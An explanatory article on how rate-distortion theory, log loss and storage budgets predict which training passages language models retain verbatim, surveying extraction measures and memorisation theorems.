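# What rate-distortion theory predicts about which training text language models keep verbatim

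## How a language model compresses text, and what counts as memorising it

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression, where the recovered copy differs somewhat from the original. It describes how few bits are needed for a given amount of error. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, laid the groundwork for it. An MP3 file, for example, takes up a fraction of the space of the original recording because it leaves out sounds that listeners would hardly hear.

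A large language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, to improve the predictions. The trained model keeps only the weights, which take up far less space than the text. Yet it can reproduce some passages word for word when a user types in their opening lines. From most passages it retains only facts, a plot or a way of writing, or nothing that anyone can find. If training is a kind of lossy compression, rate-distortion theory should help predict which passages keep their wording.

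### Prediction as compression

If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on it: 1 bit at a probability of one half, 3 bits at one eighth, almost nothing at near certainty. This quantity is the log loss, or code length. Take a sentence of five tokens, and suppose a model assigns these probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it:

| Token | Probability | Bits |
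|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| dog | 1/256 | 8 |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 |

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the whole sentence a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so encoding it takes 20 bits. Without predictions, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 16.6 bits, and the sentence would take 83.

Arithmetic coding turns these numbers into a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works with a language model. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "The" gets an interval one eighth as wide. It then divides that interval among all possible second tokens, keeps the part belonging to "dog", and repeats the process for each later token. After "cat", the interval is 2⁻²⁰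 wide. Any number inside it identifies the sentence, and a binary fraction of about 21 digits is enough to specify one. The decoder, which needs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the sentence exactly by checking at each step which token's interval contains the number.

A source's entropy is the average ideal code length over everything it produces. By Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can be shorter on average. A real model's probabilities differ from the true ones, so its codes are longer. Training shortens them because it minimises log loss, which measures their average length.

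Delétang and colleagues found that the ordinary compression program gzip reduced a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size, while Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters reduced it to 8.9%. At about four characters a token, 8.9% is a little under 3 bits a token. But the recipient also needs the model's weights to decode the text. The weights take up 14 gigabytes, so including them raised the total to 1,408.9% of the original size.

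"Compression" can mean two things here. Delétang and colleagues use a finished model to encode text without loss, with a file of bits that supplies whatever the model failed to predict. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, treat training itself as compression of the text into the weights, with no extra file. A passage's code length is the number of bits the extra file would need for that passage, so it also measures how much of the passage the weights lack. If a long passage needs only 1 bit, nearly all of it is in the weights, whether as general knowledge of the language or as a record of that passage. Telling those two apart is the main difficulty in measuring memorisation.

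### Why training must lose most of the text

The rate is the number of bits stored about the data, here in the weights. Distortion is the measured error when someone reconstructs the data from what was stored. The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below a level D:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; Y) over all ways of producing a copy Y from data X with average distortion at most D

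The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits the copy provides about the original. For example, an exact record of fair coin flips takes 1 bit per flip. If 11% of the entries may be wrong, half a bit per flip is enough. If half of them may be wrong, the record can be empty, because guessing also gets about half the flips right.

It is less obvious what should count as error in text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a text can be reworded and keep most of its meaning, so lossy text compression should be measured by how much meaning survives as well as by size. When they had a model shorten its answers before encoding them, the result took up about 3% of the original size, half of what the answers took up when encoded without shortening. The shortened answers may be almost as useful as the originals, even though they are badly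 distorted when compared token for token. A model's weights can likewise preserve a book's plot, facts or style even when the wording is highly distorted.

Conklin and colleagues apply rate-distortion theory to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They found that the activations of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, approach the best possible trade-off between information kept about the input and information useful for prediction. This supports the general view that training is lossy compression, but it does not show what the weights store about any one passage.

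A model's weights can only compress its training text lossily, because they are far too small to hold all of it exactly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which the paper puts at about 7 terabytes. That is only 3.7 bits a token, so it can't be the size of the raw text, which would be several times larger. Thirty-two gigabytes is 256 billion bits, or 0.017 bits for each training token. Even with Llama 2's general knowledge of English, reproducing Wikipedia exactly took close to 3 bits a token. At that rate, the weights could hold about half a percent of the training text without loss, and only if they held nothing else. The usable capacity is even smaller, because Morris and colleagues estimate that a parameter holds about 3.6 bits rather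 than the 32 it occupies on disk.

A language model need not lose detail evenly across its training text. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that discards fine detail. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) accept the comparison but add a correction that Cooper had made earlier with the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp. The rate-distortion function R(D) constrains average distortion, which can be very high even if a small share of the text has none.

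### Measures of memorisation

A model has memorised a passage, in the technical sense, when its weights hold information specific to that passage. Nobody can yet read this information from the weights, so most studies look for it in the model's outputs. Extraction means prompting a model to output training text it has memorised.

A model that outputs a passage from its training data has not necessarily memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this with a deliberately flawed test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They told a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat the text in the prompt, and it reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages that postdate its training. They propose a matched comparison, which runs the same test on similar text from outside the training data and counts only the excess reproduction of training text as memorisation.

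The most common test is discoverable extraction. The researcher prompts the model with the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether the continuation matches the rest token for token. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines the test for prompts of any length and uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The usual version has a 50-token prefix and requires an exact 50-token continuation. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, 50 tokens is the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence. The *First Principles* experiments show why. With 10-token continuations of Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B matched 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of later passages it had not been trained on, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be due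 to predictable text. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that memorised continuations also became more probable as prefixes grew from 32 to 64 and then 128 tokens.

Discoverable extraction counts only exact greedy copies, so it misses any passage where greedy decoding picks even one wrong token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Given the correct preceding text, every token of the continuation ranked first except the 37th, which ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token at that point and never returned to the passage. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, as most products do in some form, gave the exact text 16.2% of the time.

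Probabilistic extraction therefore measures the probability q of the exact continuation, which is the product of its 50 token probabilities. The chance of producing the text at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 16.2%, a user needs about six attempts on average. Researchers have to choose a cut-off for q, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 0.1%. To reach that cut-off, the 50 token probabilities must have a geometric mean of about 87%. Equivalently, encoding the continuation with the model must take no more than about 10 bits. Because the measure counts only exact copies, it misses copies with a changed comma and passages that the weights hold only in part.

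Near-verbatim extraction also counts copies with small changes, such as a different comma, though it still misses paraphrases. It adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the original, for instance five tokens changed, added or dropped. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact text of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. Including two slight variants brought the total to at least 35.8%. Computing the full sum is infeasible, since allowing any two substitutions in 50 tokens already gives more than a trillion variants, so the paper's method searches for the most probable ones and reports a lower bound. Counting near-verbatim copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be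 extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

*Rethinking LLM memorization* (Schwarzschild, 2024) instead defines memorisation by how short a prompt can be. Its adversarial compression ratio is the length of a passage in tokens divided by the length of the shortest prompt, however nonsensical, that makes the model output the passage. A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation. Famous quotations scored high, and news articles from after the training period did not. However, *First Principles*, which loosened the success condition slightly, found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made years after the model's training. One reason is that the ratio counts tokens when it should count bits. A prompt of 22 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 330 bits, far more than are needed to encode an ordinary 23-token sentence, so the prompt itself may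 supply the information. The ratio counts passages that a short prompt can trigger, including some that were never in the training data, and misses those for which the search finds no short prompt.

Counterfactual memorisation comes closest to a controlled experiment. It compares how well models predict a passage with and without it in their training data, to measure that passage's effect. It misses text with many near-copies elsewhere in the data, because removing one copy changes little. *Quantifying Memorization* estimates that it also requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

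The last measure is in bits from the start. Morris and colleagues object to extraction as a test because a model can produce the right string by other means; one that can do arithmetic may give the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored them. They define unintended memorisation as the information in the weights about particular training examples, beyond what is known about the source of the text in general. To estimate it they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for that general knowledge:

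unintended memorisation = log₂ (probability under the model ÷ probability under the reference), or zero if the reference predicts the passage better

This measure counts partial storage, which none of the pass-or-fail tests can do. Its weak point is the reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model whose training data contained everything the smaller model's did, so the count leaves out anything the larger model had also memorised. A total in bits also doesn't show whether the passage will ever appear in an output.

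### A 50-token passage in bits

A 50-token continuation that takes 3 bits per token to encode using only general knowledge of the language, about the rate Llama 2 reached on Wikipedia, has 150 residual bits. Residual bits are the bits still needed to encode a passage once everything it shares with other text is known. With general knowledge alone, a model would produce this continuation with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. For the model to produce it half the time, the probability has to rise to 2⁻¹, which leaves 1 bit unaccounted for, so information stored in the weights has to supply the other 149.

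A counting argument shows that this is unavoidable. After a given prefix, a model can give a probability of at least one half to at most two continuations. If s bits of the weights store the passage, those bits can be in 2ˢ states, so at most 2ˢ⁺¹ continuations can get that probability across all the states. General knowledge of the language leaves about 2¹⁵⁰ roughly equally likely continuations. For the model to be able to give that probability to whichever one was in the training data, s must be at least about 149.

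Storage can stop short of that, and the effect on output is drastic:

| Bits stored | Bits missing | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 75 | 75 | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| 130 | 20 | 1 in a million |
| 140 | 10 | 1 in a thousand |
| 149 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Each further bit a model stores doubles its chance of reproducing the passage, so the chance stays very small until the model has stored almost all of them. A model that holds 130 of the 150 bits has stored 87% of what is particular to the passage, but a user who tried a thousand times would almost certainly never see the passage reproduced.

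These chances apply to random sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.4 and every alternative has a lower one, greedy decoding prints the passage every time, while sampling would produce it about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The counting argument still applies, since greedy decoding gives one continuation for each state of the weights, but the passage's probability no longer measures how much the weights hold.

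A language model can half-store much of a real book. In the *First Principles* paper, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, a novel in its training data, and used a newer book by the same author for the matched comparison. The model gave no 50-token stretch of the newer book's own prose a probability above 10⁻²¹, or about 70 missing bits, so they counted any stretch of the older novel above that threshold as memorised. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A passage right at the threshold would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

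## What a fixed storage budget predicts

A model's weights cannot hold the residual bits of every passage, so which passages keep their wording depends on how training divides a limited number of bits among them. If training divided the bits optimally, a short calculation would give the answer. The calculation below is a simplification made for this reference, and real training need not follow it. The closest published work is *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which treats a fully trained model as the solution to a fractional knapsack problem. In that problem, a packer with limited room takes the items worth the most for their size and may cut the last one to fit.

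### Dividing the bits

Suppose the training data consist of separate passages. Passage i appears nᵢ times and has bᵢ residual bits, of which the weights store rᵢ. Each time the passage comes up, its log loss is the part that the weights lack, bᵢ − rᵢ. Training minimises the total log loss over all the text, so the best allocation solves this problem:

minimise the sum of nᵢ(bᵢ − rᵢ), keeping the sum of rᵢ at or below C

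Here C is the storage budget minus the bits used for general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues proved a result that supports such a ceiling. When the samples in a dataset are independent, the unintended memorisation of the individual samples adds up to no more than the information in the whole model.

Suppose the weights hold one bit about a passage that appears 5 times, while a passage that appears 20 times is still incomplete. Moving the bit to the more frequent passage raises the total loss by 5 and lowers it by 20, a net reduction of 15. A swap like this lowers the loss whenever a passage is incomplete and a rarer one has something stored. The best allocation therefore completes the most repeated passage, then the next most repeated, and so on until the bits run out. If they run out partway through a passage, the number of times that passage appears is the repetition threshold.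 The weights hold the full wording of every passage above the threshold and none of the residual bits of passages below it. Passages tied at the threshold can share the last bits in any way.

The number of residual bits doesn't affect this ranking. Storing a passage with 500 residual bits saves five times as much log loss as storing an equally frequent one with 100, but it also takes five times as much space.

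General knowledge competes for room under the same rule. A bit used to store a spelling pattern that recurs in a billion places can save far more than a bit used to store any one passage, so the most widely shared patterns go in first. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar order by treating training as the search for a two-part description of the data, made up of the model and the data encoded with the model's help. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the shortest possible encoding of the data for each limit on the model's complexity. As that limit rises, the best model captures syntax, then common knowledge, then rarer knowledge, and finally pure noise, such as a writer's arbitrary choice among several phrasings of a fact. But exact wording can come earlier when the training data contain many copies of the same text, because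 storing the wording of a passage that appears 1,000 times saves more per bit than storing a fact that appears in ten places.

### Why log loss leads to whole passages

The all-or-nothing result depends on a property of log loss: every stored bit about a passage is worth as much as the one before. Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, treat log loss as a distortion measure by letting the reconstruction be a set of probabilities instead of one definite copy. A language model's output has this form. They proved that the expected log loss is at least H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the text X that remains for someone who has the stored record Z. A record of R bits can remove at most R bits of uncertainty from a source with entropy H, so the distortion D is at least H − R. The best encoders reach that limit, which gives the rate-distortion function:

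R(D) = H − D

The graph of this function is a straight line. An encoder can therefore do as well as any other method by storing a fraction (H − D)/H of the source exactly and recording nothing about the rest, as No and Weissman (2017) point out in *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*.

Suppose the weights have room for 75 of the 150 residual bits in the 50-token continuation. They could hold the first 25 tokens exactly and nothing about the other 25, or half of the information about each token. Both leave a log loss of 75 bits, but only the first gives a long run of correct words. Similarly, storing half of each of two equally frequent 150-bit passages reduces log loss by the same amount as storing all of one and none of the other. Log loss therefore favours storing one whole passage first only when the counts differ. Each bit stored from the more repeated passage then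 reduces the total loss more, and because the line is straight, this remains true until the passage is complete.

### Squared error and right-or-wrong scoring

Other distortion measures lead to a different pattern. The standard textbook case is a source of Gaussian numbers, which follow a bell curve, with the squared difference between the original and the copy as the error. For a variance of σ², Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, derive

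R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ

Each bit cuts the expected error to a quarter of what it was. The first bit removes 75% of the original error, the second a further 19% and the third about 5%. Because these reductions shrink so quickly, using the next bit for a different number soon lowers the total error more.

Suppose an encoder has 3 bits to describe three independent Gaussian numbers with variances of 16, 4 and 1. The best allocation is:

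| Variance | Bits | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total error is 3. Assigning all 3 bits to the number with the largest variance would give a total error of 5.25. A fourth bit would be best split into a third of a bit for each number, which is possible when the encoder describes long sequences of such numbers together.

This procedure is called reverse water-filling. The encoder sets a common error level and gives each number just enough bits to bring its error down to that level. Numbers whose variance is already below the level get no bits. So squared error also produces a threshold, but numbers with variance above it are stored approximately instead of exactly.

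Repetition would have a weak effect under this rule. If errors in one number counted four times as much as errors in an otherwise identical number, the best allocation would give the first number only one more bit. The model would store a passage that appeared 20 times slightly more precisely than one that appeared 5 times, and no finite number of repeats would make the stored copy exact. Under log loss, by contrast, the passage that appeared 20 times gets every bit it can use before the other gets any.

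Scoring answers as right or wrong also gives a curve. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse a memory for unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers, where D is the share of answers that come out wrong:

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

The term h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. When answers are short, storing partial information about every fact can give more correct answers than storing a few facts exactly. With ten possible answers, an exact record takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. Out of 500 facts, storing 48 exactly and guessing the rest gives about 93 correct answers. Spreading the 160 bits over all 500 with an ideal code lowers the error rate from the 90% expected from guessing to 65.3%, which gives about 173 correct answers.

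That advantage nearly disappears for long passages, because it comes from h(D), which is never more than 1 bit. One bit is about 30% of a 3.32-bit answer but less than 1% of a 150-bit passage. If the score is the share of long passages reproduced exactly, the graph is almost straight, and the best way to get half of them right is to store half of them completely.

### The cost of recognising a passage

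The allocation so far leaves out what the model needs to detect when to produce a stored passage. Without this, storing the wording is useless. If the model mistook an ordinary sentence for the opening of a stored passage, it would give high probability to the wrong words, and its log loss on that sentence would rise.

Wang and colleagues first assume that this kind of lookup takes no storage, then account for the storage it needs. Recording which M of N possible items are in memory takes about as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. For 1,000 passages out of a billion, that is about 21 bits per passage. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved a minimum number of bits per fact even for a memory that only has to tell stored facts from unstored ones. If it may wrongly accept one in a thousand unstored items, the minimum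 is about 10 bits per stored fact.

A small example shows the effect of counting the bits needed to recognise a passage. Four passages compete for a budget of 1,100 bits, and recognising each one takes 50 bits, a round figure large enough to make the effect easy to see. An exact copy here means one appearance of a passage in the training text that the model would reproduce exactly.

| Passage | Appearances | Residual bits | Bits with lookup | Log loss saved if complete | Saved per bit | Exact copies per 1,000 bits |
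|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 300 | 350 | 6,000 | 17.1 | 57 |
| B | 10 | 500 | 550 | 5,000 | 9.1 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 400 | 450 | 2,000 | 4.4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 | 3.3 | 33 |

A and B take up 900 bits, which leaves 200. Storing all of C would take 450. If the encoder uses 50 bits to recognise C, it can store 150 bits of C's wording, which saves 150 × 5 = 750 bits of log loss. Storing all of D instead would take 150 bits and save only 500, and the remaining 50 bits would be just enough to recognise C, with none left for its wording. The encoder therefore minimises log loss by storing three-eighths of C's wording.

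Using the 200 bits for C would add no exact copies, because C would still be 250 bits short. An encoder built to produce as many exact copies as possible would use the 200 bits for D, which adds five.

If a is the lookup cost, the value of completing a passage is:

log loss saved per bit = nᵢbᵢ/(bᵢ + a)

exact copies gained per bit = nᵢ/(bᵢ + a)

As a passage's residual bits bᵢ increase, the log loss saved per bit of storage rises, because the lookup cost is spread over a larger saving. The number of exact copies gained per bit falls, because each copy takes more room. Minimising log loss therefore favours surprising text, while maximising exact copies favours predictable text. For C and D, which appear equally often, the difference in exact copies is much larger than the difference in log loss. Completing C saves a third more log loss per bit, while completing D gives three times as many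 exact copies per bit.

The storage needed to recognise a passage also affects how often it must appear to be worth completing. If the last bits of the budget save 5 bits of log loss each, a passage is worth completing when nᵢ is above 5(1 + 50/bᵢ). A passage with 500 residual bits must appear more than 5.5 times, and one with 10 residual bits must appear more than 30 times. Storing a few unpredictable words inside an otherwise predictable passage may save too little log loss to justify the bits used to recognise it.

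Language models train on log loss, so the log loss rule should govern what their weights store. But most memorisation tests count exact copies, and such tests can find predictable text more often whichever rule training follows. If a model stores half of each passage's residual bits, a user can still extract a passage that lacks 10 of 20 bits, but not one that lacks 75 of 150. A high extraction rate for predictable text is therefore weak evidence that training allocated more bits to it.

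### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes an optimal encoder. Gu and colleagues similarly assume that the model has reached the lowest loss its capacity allows. In practice, models are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text and is not guaranteed to find the best allocation of storage. Wang and colleagues show that the effect of more data depends on how a learner allocates its storage. More data never raise the overall error of a learner that can store some facts and ignore the rest. But if all the facts have to share one fixed representation, each new fact leaves fewer bits for the others, and recall of the old facts gets worse. A model of that kind could lose even its most repeated passages as the training data grew.

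Llama 3.1 70B stores *The Da Vinci Code* only partially, which fits poorly with an optimal encoder. Much of the novel is in the weights but too incomplete to extract, whereas an optimal encoder would partially store only passages at the threshold. The novel's many equally frequent passages might all lie at the threshold and share the last of the budget, but that would be a coincidence. Gradient descent may spread bits more widely than an optimal encoder would.

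The calculation also treats passages as independent, so that bits stored about one passage give no information about another. Real training data contain many quotations, new editions and copied pages. Wang and colleagues model a simple form of this overlap, in which one stored fact answers several questions, so the same number of bits covers more questions. For text, the natural fix is to count how many times shared wording appears. If 1,000 websites carry the same poem, each with a different typo, the poem's wording has a count of about 1,000 and each typo has a count of 1. This works less well for looser resemblances, such as two news reports that use the same press release, because it is hard to decide which wording counts as shared.

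Finally, the calculation treats the budget as fixed, regardless of the data or the training run. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for unstructured facts can be much smaller than the number of parameters suggests. Regularisation, which covers training techniques that discourage a model from fitting individual examples, reduces this memory. General skills such as grammar and reasoning also lower the loss more than isolated facts do, so they take up capacity first. Two models of the same size could therefore have different values of C if their training data or settings differed.

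### Six predictions

Taken at face value, the calculation makes six predictions about real models.

1. The total number of bits stored about particular passages levels off at a budget that grows with the number of parameters. While the data are small enough to fit, the weights can hold every passage completely, including those that appear once. After that, more data change which passages the weights hold but do not raise the total. Below the ceiling, added capacity should translate directly into lower loss. For facts that all appear equally often, Gu and colleagues proved that the loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows, until the model has stored them all.

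2. Models keep passages in order of repetition, and only those above a threshold. No single number of repeats is enough for every model, because the threshold depends on the budget and on how many other passages have higher counts. Suppose the passages have similar numbers of residual bits, and the number that appear at least n times is proportional to 1/n. Doubling the budget then halves the threshold. A larger model should therefore keep everything that a smaller one keeps from the same data, along with some rarer passages.

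3. The effect of surprise depends on the distortion measure. Among passages that appear equally often, an encoder that minimises log loss should give a slight advantage to the surprising ones. An encoder that maximises exact copies should give a strong advantage to the predictable ones. Without a lookup cost, surprise would make no difference under log loss.

4. Added text displaces a passage only if it is worth more per bit. In the example above, the last 200 bits of the budget save 750 bits of log loss, or 3.75 each. Thousands of extra passages that appeared twice each would save less than 2 per bit, so they would change nothing. One extra passage with 300 residual bits and 30 appearances would take 350 bits of the budget. C would lose everything it had, and B would go from complete to 150 bits short, so it would no longer come out verbatim. The volume of added text is therefore a poor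 guide to dilution. However, ordinary prose also adds to the counts of the patterns it shares with older text. A very large amount of it could displace a passage without containing any repeats, by making finer general knowledge worth storing.

5. Below the threshold, only what a passage shares with other text survives. In a matched comparison, such a passage should be no easier to predict than similar text the model never saw. Its gist can still survive, because facts and habits of style have counts of their own. A novel might appear twice in the training data while 500 reviews and summaries retell its plot. The name of its hero might occur 2,000 times in each copy. The plot and the name could then be far above the threshold when most of the sentences are below it.

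6. The order and timing of exposure do not matter. The total that the encoder minimises contains the number of times a passage appears and nothing about when. Twenty appearances at the start of training should count for as much as twenty at the end, and twenty in a row for as much as twenty spread over the whole run. There is good reason to doubt this one, since gradient descent takes the text in sequence and every later batch changes the weights that hold the earlier ones.

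## Theorems about learning with limited memory

The allocation in the previous section minimises log loss on the training text. A model also has to predict text it has never seen, and some theorems show that the details of single training examples can be essential for that. Others give the fewest bits a learner needs for a given quality of recall. Nearly all of this work concerns labels or short facts, so it applies to verbatim memory only with some adjustment.

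### Rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies programs that learn to label examples, such as photographs of birds. The examples fall into many subpopulations, for instance one species seen from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which is called a long-tailed distribution. A training set therefore contains many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. If the other examples give no clue to a singleton's label, the program can only memorise the label or guess.

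Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised a label by the difference that one example makes:

memorisation = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

Memorising a singleton's label helps with new examples from the same subpopulation. The main theorem gives the cost of failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model mislabels

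Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among n training examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E stands for the average,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The denominator is proportional to the chance of appearing exactly once. The numerator has an extra factor of α, so the ratio is the average frequency in those cases. Labels carry no information about frequencies in this setting, so each singleton's expected frequency given the training set is τ₁. Each singleton the learner gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to its expected error. In the basic version, all examples of a subpopulation are identical. When they vary, the result holds to the extent that fitting one example also changes the model's predictions for others like it.

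If 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation. Each singleton the learner mislabels adds about 0.47/n to its error rate, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on all the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

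Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will almost certainly never recur. Memorising those is a waste, but a learner can't tell which ones they are. Suppose half the data come from n/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n² each. About 27% of the singletons then belong to the first group and are worth memorising. A learner that doesn't know the frequencies has to memorise the other 73% as well to be sure of including them. Feldman also proved that memorising singletons has almost no benefit if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n.

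In follow-up experiments on image datasets, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found training examples whose removal made a model fail on visually similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features.

Feldman's theorem places no limit on storage, so it is compatible with a repetition threshold. An encoder that runs short of space drops the singletons first, and the theorem gives the resulting loss of accuracy. A label also takes much less space than its example. Specifying one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, and a learner can memorise a photograph's label without storing the photograph.

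### Irrelevant details

For some tasks, a learner must retain nearly the whole example. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simplified version of next-token prediction in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name, the start of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Noise may have flipped some of the bits. At test time, the model receives the start of the same string, up to a new random point, and must predict the next bit.

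When a subpopulation appears only once in training, that example is the learner's only information about the string. Any bit in it could be the answer to a test question, so the learner has to store them all, including the bits that noise has flipped, because it can't distinguish those from the rest.

The proof treats learning as a game between two players. Alice sees the training example and sends Bob a message, which plays the part of the model. Bob sees the test question and has to answer it. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob will need, so a short message can't serve him well. For a single noise-free example, a learner whose error is within a small ε of the optimum must store at least about

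(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the example and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. With strings of 999 bits the average example has 500, and a learner within one percentage point of the optimum has to store about 429 of them.

For a whole training set X of n examples, a model M and a true data distribution P, the theorem is

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The model must hold at least a constant fraction of the roughly nd bits in the data. Conditioning on P excludes what an observer who knew the source would already know, so the quantity is a theoretical counterpart of the unintended memorisation that Morris and colleagues estimate. The result depends on having many singletons. If n examples come from n equally common subpopulations, about 37% of the examples are singletons. With a few times n log n examples from the same subpopulations, there are almost none,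 and the guarantee weakens.

In a second task, each subpopulation fixes a few positions in a string of d bits and leaves the others random, and the model has to identify the subpopulation of a new string. One example doesn't reveal which positions matter, so the learner has to store the random ones too. Several examples would show which positions vary. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) show in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that with k examples of the same subpopulation, the learner has to store about d/4ᵏ bits of irrelevant detail, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from one example to five cuts this requirement by a factor of 256. In a similar task with Gaussian data, the requirement falls only as d/k.

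This is consistent with the prediction that repetition increases memorisation, because the two results concern different kinds of repetition. A learner can compare five different examples to find out which details vary. Extra copies of one example add no new information, but each copy raises the log loss saved by storing the details. A model trained on five independent reports of an earthquake should therefore gain less from storing any one report's wording than a model trained on one report five times.

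Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the second task and recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits in the singletons. The theorem guarantees only that the information is in the model, not that anyone can extract it.

As the first section showed, a large language model's weights are far too small to hold a sizeable fraction of its training data, so the model can't be close to optimal on tasks like these. The theorem then implies that the model loses accuracy on rare material, and gives no reason to expect that it has memorised that material.

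### Telling facts from non-facts

The previous section counted the bits a model needs to recognise a stored passage, using a result that Guo and Li proved for facts. Their setting is a universe of u plausible statements, of which n are facts. The facts follow no pattern, like a list of valid serial numbers. After training, the model gives every statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Let F be the distribution of scores on facts and G the distribution on non-facts. When facts make up a tiny share of the universe, the minimum storage is

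n × KL(F ‖ G) bits, where KL(F ‖ G) = the sum over scores x of F(x) log₂(F(x)/G(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how surprising the facts' scores would be to someone who expected them to follow the non-facts' distribution. To see where the formula comes from, let p = n/u be the share of facts and let H = pF + (1 − p)G be the distribution of scores over all statements. One score then carries this much information about whether its statement is a fact:

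p × KL(F ‖ H) + (1 − p) × KL(G ‖ H)

Multiplying by u/n, which is the same as dividing by p, gives the bits per fact. As p shrinks, H approaches G. The first term approaches KL(F ‖ G), and the second vanishes even after the division. Guo and Li also show that some codes reach this minimum.

The simplest case is a memory that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share e of the non-facts. F puts all its probability on the score 1, where G has probability e, so the sum has one term and the memory needs log₂(1/e) bits per fact. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that is about 6.6 bits. A counting argument gives the same figure. In a long numbered list of random rules that each accept 1% of all statements, a given rule accepts all n facts with probability 1/100ⁿ, so the first suitable rule is likely to be around number 100ⁿ. Writing down its number takes n log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6 bits per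 fact.

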